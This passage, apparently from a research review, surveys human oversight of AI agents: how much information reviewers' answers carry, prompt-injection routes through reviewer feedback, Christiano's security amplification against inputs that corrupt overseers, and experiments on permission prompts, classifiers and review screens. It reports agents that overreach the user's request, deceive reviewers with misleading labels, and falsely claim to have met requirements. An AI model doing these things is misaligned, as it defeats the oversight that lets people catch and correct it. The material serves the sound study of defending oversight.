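The reviewer's instruction to send only the totals and wait until someone had looked at the vendor's note was sixteen words long. English is predictable, so a real sentence of that length carries far less than 213 bits, but still much more than the form does.

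Clicks are predictable too. If a reviewer approves a share p of requests, the average information per answer is:

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At a 97% approval rate, this comes to about 0.19 bits, because most answers are the expected approval and only the rare rejection conveys much information.

Bits measure how varied the answers are, though, not how accurate they are. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin produces a full bit per answer. Reviewers A and B from the earlier example both produced 0.19 bits per answer, although A caught 18 of the 20 dangerous requests and B caught only one. A more useful measure is mutual information, which is how much an answer reduces uncertainty about whether the request was dangerous. It is about 0.09 bits per answer for A and about 0.0002 for B. A perfect reviewer would reach 0.14 bits with less varied answers than B's, because they would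 reject only the 20 dangerous requests.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, separates two places where information can get lost. A person first forms a judgment from what they value, then expresses the judgment as an answer, and no more can get through than the narrower of these two stages allows. For a task with right and wrong actions, Cao's theorem gives a minimum error rate:

error rate ≥ 1 − (capacity in bits + 1) ÷ log₂ M

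M is the number of equally likely things the person might want, each calling for a different action. If M is 1,024, the system will be wrong at least 80% of the time after a one-bit click, and at least 37% of the time after the 5.3-bit form. These minimums understate the error. After one click, the system's best guess would be right only about twice in 1,024 tries.

According to Cao, collecting more answers of the same kind cannot push the error below this limit. This result assumes that each case brings a new aim, which the system has to learn from that case's answer. If the reviewer's aim stays the same, information from successive answers can add up, just as twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one object from a million. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) takes this cumulative view. It estimates that people supply about 1 to 2 bits per comparison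 when training language models, and predicts that the number of comparisons needed rises in proportion to the gap in capacity between the AI and the person. A plain choice between two outputs conveys at most 1 bit, so reaching the higher estimate requires more information, such as a rating of how much better one output is.

Cao expects judgment to be the narrower stage in most cases, because people simplify problems to save effort. If so, a text box helps a reviewer who understands the request and has more to say than the buttons allow, but does little for one who has barely read it. Requiring more detail can also lose information. A radiologist may sense that a draft report is wrong without being able to say why, and a form that requires an error type or a written reason then loses a judgment that a simple Reject button would have recorded.

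The system still has to interpret the reviewer's answer. A designer can decide in advance what each button does, but a model has to work out what a written answer means when it arrives. A written answer carries many bits, but the model may misread it and the agent may then do the wrong thing. For example, "Hold off on the auditor until Friday" could mean delaying this email, stopping all contact, or sending the file on Friday without asking again.

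### What an answer can carry back

Extra room in the answer also helps an attacker, for example when the reviewer pastes the vendor's note into the text box. A format too small to hold a sentence prevents this, even if the reviewer is careless.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, apply this restriction between two AI models. The first model reads untrusted material but cannot act on it. It may pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the designer has vetted, the same kinds of answers a structured form collects, to a second model, which acts without ever seeing the material. Jacob and colleagues compared three agents with and without the restriction.

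| Task | Successful attacks, unrestricted | Successful attacks, restricted | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The form did not hurt performance where a few values were enough, such as a list of free time slots. It hurt performance a lot on bug reports, even though it offered more than fifty bug categories along with file and line numbers, because people explain bugs in prose. AI models filled in these forms, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would do it. The security argument applies more readily to people, since it depends on what the fields can hold and not on who fills them in.

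A field is safe only if it is small. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message. The options also have to come from someone trustworthy. If an agent that has read the vendor's note writes the options, one button might be labelled "Send the totals and update the payment details as requested". Clicking it conveys one bit but approves everything the label describes. Counting bits understates the risk whenever the agent proposing the action also writes the options.

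A restricted format also doesn't stop an attacker from supplying false values. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks on control flow, which give the agent new instructions, from attacks on data flow, which feed it wrong information within its original task. Their system hides the parts of a web page that outsiders can write. The agent can ask a separate model about the hidden text but gets back only values such as a number, a date or a choice from a list. None of the instruction attacks they tested succeeded. An attacker could still make the separate model answer "yes" when the agent asks whether an issue is critical, or make that model identify the wrong item, so that the agent performs its original task on an item the attacker chose.

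Some tasks need actual text, such as a summary of a requested feature. For these, Nikolić and colleagues let the text through if the user approves it. On a test suite built around the software site GitLab, this restored the performance the agent had without the defence. The security guarantee then depends on the user not approving malicious content. Approving a passage that contains planted instructions is injection through the reviewer, even though the reviewer only clicked a button.

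### Limiting what the reviewer sees

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued for limiting what reaches the reviewer as well as what the reviewer sends back. He worries that some inputs, which he calls attacks, could stop even a well-meaning overseer from cooperating. An example is a clever argument that sabotage is the right thing to do. Adding more reviewers doesn't help if they are alike, because ten copies of the same person would all fall for the same argument.

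Iterated amplification is a plan for training AI in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many AI assistants, a new AI learns to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. Security amplification is Christiano's proposal for making the team harder to attack than any of its members. The team splits each question into simpler ones until no member has to look at anything complicated. If the simplest attack on a person is more complex than any of these simpler questions, no member ever sees an attack. Building teams out of teams would then raise the complexity an attack needs, until no attack of a feasible size remains.

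Christiano tentatively defines the complexity of a question as −log μ, where μ is the chance that someone choosing questions at random, by any harmless method they could think of, would pick it. Splitting a question can reduce complexity because a piece no longer reveals which question it came from. "When did it happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If every question breaks into 16 pieces, each piece has to lose about 5 bits of information about the original. Christiano doubts that this is the right definition and expects someone to find a better one.

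Someone also has to check that the simple pieces are safe. Ten people who each examine a question every 30 seconds would get through about 2 million in a year, and Christiano thought that picking out the suspicious ones could make the search 10 to 1,000 times more effective. This led to two guesses, neither based on an experiment. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ possible inputs (about 27 bits) contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and did not know where in between attacks would appear.

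William Saunders, who wrote an explanation of the plan, distinguished two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can read whatever fits into the available time, from about 15 minutes to a day. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set, and may pass other material along without looking at it. Saunders estimated that Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ inputs corresponds to 10 to 38 words of typical English, or two to seven words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000.

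Almost every review screen is high-bandwidth by this standard. The nine letters in "report.csv" would carry about 42 bits if an attacker could choose each one freely. Nobody could test every possible name on a reviewer to get the kind of assurance Christiano wanted, though that hardly makes file names dangerous.

### What a narrow view loses

Saunders pointed out that if an overseer can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, someone could in principle record the person's answer to each one and use the resulting table instead. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of table lookups could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. The same reasoning applies to a bare permission prompt. If the screen shows only that the action is an email and that the auditor is an approved recipient, a fixed rule could give the same answer as the reviewer, faster and without fatigue.

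People also know things that they can use only when they see a whole task. Someone fluent in French can translate a sentence without being able to state the rules they follow. Splitting the sentence into fragments makes this knowledge useless. After enough splitting, the team may be left with advice like looking the words up in a dictionary.

Wei Dai, who raised the translation problem, extended it to the overseer's willingness to help. A helpful person forms a picture of whoever is asking, guesses what they mean and weighs the request against their other interests, mostly without being able to explain how. Dai expected that an overseer who saw only fragments would take requests too literally and often miss ambiguity in a sentence. A system with such overseers could try to learn these skills from people outside it, but showing those people large pieces of material might corrupt them too,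 and small pieces would not convey enough.

Christiano accepted that the team would lose some abilities and proposed splitting the tasks anyway. The team could learn to make good use of outside help, such as human translators. Christiano also separated competence from cooperation. If a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks a bank without realising that the user would object, Christiano considers this a serious mistake but not a refusal to cooperate, and a more competent system would avoid it. The fragments therefore need to preserve cooperation from the start, while competence can grow with the team.

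Dai acknowledged misreading how much Christiano's idea of cooperation demanded, but still doubted that a team of such limited overseers could safely learn enough to be useful. Christiano thought the objection was reasonable but not decisive.

Christiano also offered a game as evidence that small pieces can be enough. Two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends the claim about ears by pointing to two lines that meet at an angle, and continues down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. A critic replied that this works only for differences people can put into words. Most people can tell two similar faces apart but could not explain how.

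Participants also discussed a hybrid in which overseers with a wide view design the narrow system and then hand over to it. This would reduce how much risky material the overseers see, but an input that had corrupted them might also corrupt their design. Participants did not find a test that could settle the debate.

### Both channels together

Most deception doesn't require the inputs Christiano worried about, which turn the reviewer against the job. An agent that labels the invoice rows "summary" can get approval from a reviewer who is still honest and trying to help. If the only possible labels are "summary" and "raw data", the lie takes only one bit, so no limit on the size of the display would keep it out. A smaller display can even make the lie more effective by leaving out the evidence against it. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers missed more forbidden requests on the screens that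 showed less.

A menu therefore limits injection through the reviewer but gives no protection against a misleading display.

| Format | What the format adds to the channel to the reviewer | What the channel from the reviewer can carry | What a misleading display can still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | The wording and order of the options | 1 bit for two options, 2 bits for four | A wrong click, or approval of a label the attacker influenced |
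| Structured form | Field names, limited values and any prefilled answers | 5.3 bits for a 4 × 5 × 2 form, more with number fields | A false value in a valid field |
| Free-form feedback | Little, unless the reviewer is editing a draft | Tens to hundreds of bits in one sentence | A wrong instruction, or planted text copied into the answer |

A designer can set how much the reviewer sees separately from how much the reviewer can send back. A reviewer could read the agent's full log and answer with a short form, which provides the evidence without letting text planted in the log return to the agent through the answer. Pairing a one-line prompt with a large text box would give the reviewer little evidence but a great deal of authority to pass on.

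The form could also let the reviewer write comments that the agent can't read. Jacob and colleagues describe opaque variables, an idea they credit to Simon Willison, which hold text that a person can read but the acting model cannot. If a review screen stored comments this way, a security colleague would see the warning about the vendor's note, while the agent would receive only "reject, wrong content". The agent would also miss the reviewer's request to send the totals instead, unless the form had a field for choosing another file.

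## Experiments on approving the actions of AI agents

Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people stop an unwanted action when an AI agent asks for permission. In all three, people approved or rejected each request. The experiments differed in what the screen showed, how many requests each person faced, and whether people could decide anything in advance.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

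The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user before running commands. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) checks the commands instead and blocks the dangerous ones.

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the researchers were studying their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

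The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
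| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught almost nothing that the classifier missed. If a command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than the classifier's own. People might do better in this arrangement, though, because they would see far fewer prompts.

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It is harder to tell how well the figure reflects behavior outside the study. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and may have assumed, correctly, that a study would not let them damage anything, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer connected to a live customer database. But people often take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them, so the test environment could have pushed the rate in either direction.

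Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue or habit, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others. For example, people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so the late group could have included more careless testers from the start. Harder commands late in the session are a less likely explanation, since the classifier would probably have missed more of them too.

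Even the early testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands. Fatigue within the session therefore cannot explain most of the failure.

Anthropic also does not report how many routine prompts the testers rejected, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity, d′. If they rejected 3% of routine prompts, about as many as Claude Code's users do, d′ would be about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6%, the same rate as for dangerous prompts, d′ would be zero, meaning their answers were unrelated to whether a prompt was dangerous.

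In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These tests came before the tester experiment and used different actions, so their results cannot simply be combined with the 89%.

That earlier test also shows how far a threshold can move the results. The classifier starts with a quick check, which is instructed to block when in doubt. Alone, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the routine actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding a slower check, which reconsiders whatever the quick one flagged, removed nearly all the false rejections but let more of the overreaching actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed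 it as something the user had agreed to. A user's request to clean up a set of code changes, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic wrote that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The tester experiment provides little evidence about such a person, because it compares the classifier with typical reviewers in a test environment. That comparison is relevant to choosing a default, but not to guarding a power station.

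Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it advertises that teams using auto mode finish more work. It does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were. The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier was a better safeguard than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting prompt injection.

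### More facts or a better arrangement

Hossain and colleagues did measure false rejections. They tested each of their four screens on 20 volunteers, who reviewed requests such as one to send report.csv to the auditor. The last column below is calculated from the pooled counts.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved, of 120 | Permitted requests approved, of 120 | Median decision time | Sensitivity d′ |
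|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
| The exact details as well | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

The first three screens differ in how many facts they contain, and the last two contain the same facts in different arrangements. Forbidden approvals fell by 37 in total. The added facts account for 27 of that drop, and the new arrangement accounts for the other 10.

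The benefit of the arrangement is much less certain than the table suggests. The 95% interval around the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For permitted requests, the estimated reduction was 1.7 points, with an interval from a reduction of 10.9 points to an increase of 7.5, so the arrangement might also have made people reject more good requests. The evidence that it saved time is a little better. People decided about five seconds faster than with the log, although the interval for that difference only just excluded zero.

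The experiment cannot show whether the user's instructions or the log helped, because the third screen added both together. Someone who knows that the auditor should get only totals may need just one line about where the file came from. The first two screens did not display the user's instructions, so many mistaken approvals there would not count as automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense.

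The new arrangement seemed to help when a request was forbidden only because of earlier steps. People approved 22 of 80 such requests with the new arrangement and 29 of 80 with the log. In tasks with 12 steps, where a log is tedious to piece together, the figures were 13 of 60 and 20 of 60. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 on both screens. A single sentence about the consequence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files. These groups are small and overlap, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

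Better evidence took longer to read. The median decision took twice as long on the fullest screen as on the barest, and participants rated the work as more demanding, at 43 on a 100-point scale against 27 for the barest. Applying the experiment's rates to the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, illustrates what this would mean in a real queue.

| | Barest screen | Fullest screen |
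|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected, of 20 | 9 | 15 |
| Good requests rejected, of 980 | 82 | 139 |
| Time at the median pace | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

Stopping six more dangerous requests would take nearly five more hours and lead to 57 more needless rejections. That could be worthwhile if one leaked file would ruin a company, but it might not be if someone can easily undo the action.

The rates probably would not carry over to such a queue. Half of the requests in the experiment were forbidden, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer who sees two bad requests in a hundred. The participants came from social media communities, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

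Every statement of the consequence that participants saw was also correct, and in a real product, software would have to produce these statements. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. The monitor could also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs under attack, one agent carried out 52 forbidden actions without this block and 6 with it, while the harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. As in Anthropic's experiment, software did better than people had, but this monitor received complete and trustworthy records of everything the agent did.

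Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking what the monitor can identify and sending the unknown cases to a person, with an explanation of what evidence is missing. They did not test whether people would notice a wrong consequence statement.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A summary that repeats the agent's own mistakes can mislead the person reading it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied such summaries in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

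In the first study, participants used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave the wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. When the agent paused for approval, four participants wanted to suggest an alternative, but they could only accept or reject.

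The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows those steps, but it can hide a mistake made in carrying one out.

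For the third study, the researchers recruited new participants and built the checklist into the agent's full log. Each participant judged four answers on the original screen and four on the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The checklist followed the agent's account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green check mark.

Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) on the original screen and 37 (77.1%) on the new one. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers on both screens, so the improvement came entirely from two fewer rejections of correct answers.

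Participants who caught an error did so faster on the new screen, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271 on the original. But when they missed one, their confidence in the wrong answer was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. That comparison is based on only 11 misses on each screen, and the interval for the difference barely excludes zero. If the effect is real, the new screen gave people who had missed an error less reason to check again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green check marks contributed to the higher confidence.

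Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the screens. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

*HANSEL* (2026), another tool for checking web agents, produced similar results. It picks out evidence from the agent's work and lets the user explore it. Participants checked the agent's work more efficiently with the tool, but their accuracy was not significantly different (82.1% with it and 75.0% without). When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave the right one in only 67.9% of trials with the tool and 60.7% without it.

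Confidence was also a poor guide to how well people found defects in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). The 36 participants oversaw agents on several tasks and were about equally confident on all of them, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They tested and inspected the agents' work, but not in a way that would have revealed a hidden defect, so the number of tests they ran would also have been a poor guide to what they had missed.

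### Rules written in advance

A user tired of approval prompts could set rules in advance, such as never allowing an agent to delete anything. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether such rules protect people better than approving each action.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day. It proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions the tasks did not call for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

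One group approved or rejected all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information). Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

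| | Approved each action | Model screened first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either.

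The main reason is that most of the rules only postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under an "ask" rule, the user still gets an ordinary permission prompt when the agent tries to act.

| Rule that applied | Cases of overreach | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
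| Total | 245 | 97 | 148 |

The wording of the menu helps explain why people chose "ask". "Spend money" covered both the ride that the user had requested and the lounge pass that nobody had requested. "Allow" would have permitted both purchases, and "never" would have blocked both. The menu did not offer a rule such as "spend money only on things I have asked for", so "ask" was the closest available answer. The "never" rules that some participants chose blocked 11 required actions.

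A coarse menu is only part of the explanation, however. Both of the actions that read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". They could not know that both would be overreach when they wrote the rule, and someone who cannot foresee what an assistant will need may sensibly choose to be asked.

People with rules approved 67% of the overreach that reached them in a prompt, compared with 40% among people who were asked about each action. Selection could explain some of this gap, because participants who would never let an assistant read their messages could say so in a rule, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But selection cannot explain why more overreach went ahead in total among people with rules, because that comparison also includes the overreach that "never" rules blocked.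 People who had written rules may have felt protected and read the prompts less carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

Yan had asked participants beforehand how they would treat similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" but then written a rule that led to a prompt asking them to approve the matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. A considered answer given in advance may therefore have little effect unless it is binding. Experts can give way too. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that data analysts often abandoned a side they had already taken after an AI agent argued for the other.

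Recruitment probably did not distort the result. The study first assigned people to groups at random but later added participants only to the group that wrote rules, which could have skewed the comparison. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between writing rules and approving each action was 25.0 points, slightly larger than in the full sample.

A more serious limit is that "overreach" means only that the task did not call for an action, and people can still welcome an action they didn't request. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Some may have wanted travel insurance, particularly since they were spending imaginary money. Approving these actions is less clearly a mistake than approving the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so a 40% block rate doesn't mean that people failed 60% of the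 time.

### How often people are asked and when they decide

The catch rates in these experiments range from 14% to 76%. The share of bad requests varied just as widely.

| Reviewers | Bad requests among the prompts | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 in a session | 14% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, barest screen | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |
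| Yan, approving each action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Yan, after screening by a model | 7 of 10 | 54% | 3% of all required actions |

Reviewers caught the smallest share of bad requests in the experiments where such requests were rarest. Signal detection theory predicts this, because it makes sense to require stronger evidence before rejecting a request when nearly all requests are safe. The experiments in the table also differed in their reviewers, tasks and dangers, so they can't prove that rarity lowered the catch rate. But they do suggest that an experiment with many bad requests will overstate the share that reviewers using the same screen would catch in everyday use.

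Asking people for approval less often did not by itself help them block overreach. In Yan's experiment, screening by a model reduced the prompts from 18 to 10 and raised the share of overreach among them from 39% to 70%, but people blocked slightly less of the overreach. The session may have been too short to show a benefit, since 18 prompts in about ten minutes is a light load compared with the 50 or more after which Anthropic's testers did worst. To measure the effect of repetition properly, researchers would need to show the same dangerous request after a randomly chosen number of routine ones and count how many routine ones people reject.

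Deciding in advance mattered mainly when it removed a later prompt. A "never" rule blocked every action it covered, including some useful ones, while the result of an "ask" rule still depended on what the user did under pressure when prompted. Advance rules are therefore most useful when users can describe a whole category of actions they would always refuse.

Software that screens actions still leaves some of them to people. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the user may start getting prompts just when the agent is doing something unusual. Anthropic's experiment did not test how people respond to these prompts. The nearest evidence comes from Yan's second group, who knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of and still approved 46% of the overreach. Their prompts described each action but did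 not include the assistant's reason for referring it to them. Adding that reason and a consequence statement like those Hossain and colleagues designed might make the remaining prompts easier to judge, but none of these experiments tested the two together.

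## Experiments on effort, order and justification in reviewing AI suggestions

Reviewers often check an AI's conclusion rather than a proposed action. For example, an analyst confirms a figure that software has read from a report, or a doctor agrees with a suggested diagnosis. Designers can ask reviewers to type a correction, hide the AI's answer until reviewers have given their own, or display the AI's reasons. They hope these changes will make reviewers think harder, but experiments have had mixed results.

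### When only disagreement takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table of emissions, gave the AI's figure for one year and one category, and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

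The experiment varied three things, in all eight combinations. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The AI's first three answers were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 paid for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. A week earlier, 1,230 participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI.

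| What differed | Effect on flagging | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Having to type the right value | Fewer flags, with more missed errors and fewer false rejections | 68% with the requirement, 66% without |
| First three answers all wrong or all correct | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference |
| Chance of a bonus | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference |
| More favourable attitude to AI | Fewer flags and more missed errors | Lower |

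People who had to type a value missed more errors but were slightly more accurate overall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy rose by two points while the catch rate fell, so the false rejection rate must have fallen by roughly five points or more. The difference in accuracy was no longer significant after Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. Having to type a value seems to have made people more reluctant to object, without making them much better or worse at the task overall.

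A simple calculation shows why the threshold would rise. Suppose a reviewer thinks the figure is wrong with probability p. Giving the right answer is worth 1 to them, and typing a correction costs them e. Accepting the figure is then worth 1 − p on average, and flagging it is worth p − e, so the reviewer should flag it only when:

p > (1 + e) ÷ 2

If flagging takes no extra work, the reviewer flags any figure that is more likely wrong than right. If the effort of typing a correction offsets a fifth of the value of a right answer, they accept figures with up to a 60% chance of being wrong. Correcting a figure also takes the most effort when the reviewer knows least, since they may see that it is wrong without knowing what it should be. An office that demands a written reason only from staff who overrule the machine creates the same imbalance.

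This calculation leaves out the possibility that someone who looks for the right value will find that the AI's value was correct, and so avoid a false rejection. But one correct figure, from BlackBerry's report, looked wrong to people who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it. Typing could have raised accuracy merely by discouraging people from objecting to that figure, without making anyone more careful.

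In many organisations a missed error does more damage than a needless flag, because the error stays in the data, whereas somebody can recheck a flagged figure. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only judge whether figures are right and a different group correct those it flags. A designer could also ask reviewers to type the value they read in the table whether or not they agree with the AI, so that agreeing would take as much work as disagreeing.

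The type of error affected detection far more than the typing requirement did. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. They spent almost the same time on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so no one could have told from a log of review times where they were struggling.

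The experiment was a weak test of bonuses because an average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, an expected gain of 7.5 pence. The lack of an effect from the early answers is also hard to interpret, because a person who overlooked the three early errors had no reason to trust the AI less.

People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, and participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. However, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave an advantage to people inclined to reject them. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so they might have been the less accurate group if the AI had been wrong only 2% of the time.

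### Answering before the AI does

A commit-first screen asks for the reviewer's own answer before revealing the AI's. The reviewer therefore has to look at the evidence and form a judgment to compare with the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques meant to keep people from accepting advice without thinking. In *To trust or to think* (2021), the usual reference on cognitive forcing with AI, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that it can reduce overreliance.

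Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) did not find this benefit in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers to simulate a system that was breaking down. It was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before classifying each sound, while the other half classified it first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

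Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so accuracy there was the share of its errors that physicians caught. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first caught 65% of its errors, while those who committed to their own answer first caught 52%.

That gap is weak evidence that committing first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and individuals differed widely, so a rough 95% interval runs from about 2 points in favour of committing first to 27 points against it. The two groups also did about equally well over the whole experiment. Still, if committing first protects people from a failing AI, its advantage should have been clearest in the last block.

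In the commit-first group, physicians' accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not change significantly over the four blocks. Once the AI became unreliable, however, their final accuracy fell below their initial accuracy because they abandoned correct answers. They also became less confident in their initial answers, although these were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that being told the AI was 96% accurate led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

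Given that claim, deferring to the AI was reasonable at first. If a physician working alone is right 78% of the time, the AI really is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the AI will be right in about 87% of the cases where they disagree. The physicians' mistake was to keep deferring after the AI had become too unreliable to justify it, and few of them noticed the decline. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

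Software could have detected the malfunction more easily. The physician in this example would disagree with a 96% accurate AI in two or three cases out of ten, and with an AI that is always wrong in about eight. A commit-first screen records every disagreement, including those in which the physician later accepts the AI's answer, so a hospital could watch for a sudden rise. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor for malfunctions themselves, because they can see patterns across many cases. Committing first might be more useful for supplying data for that monitoring than for improving each decision.

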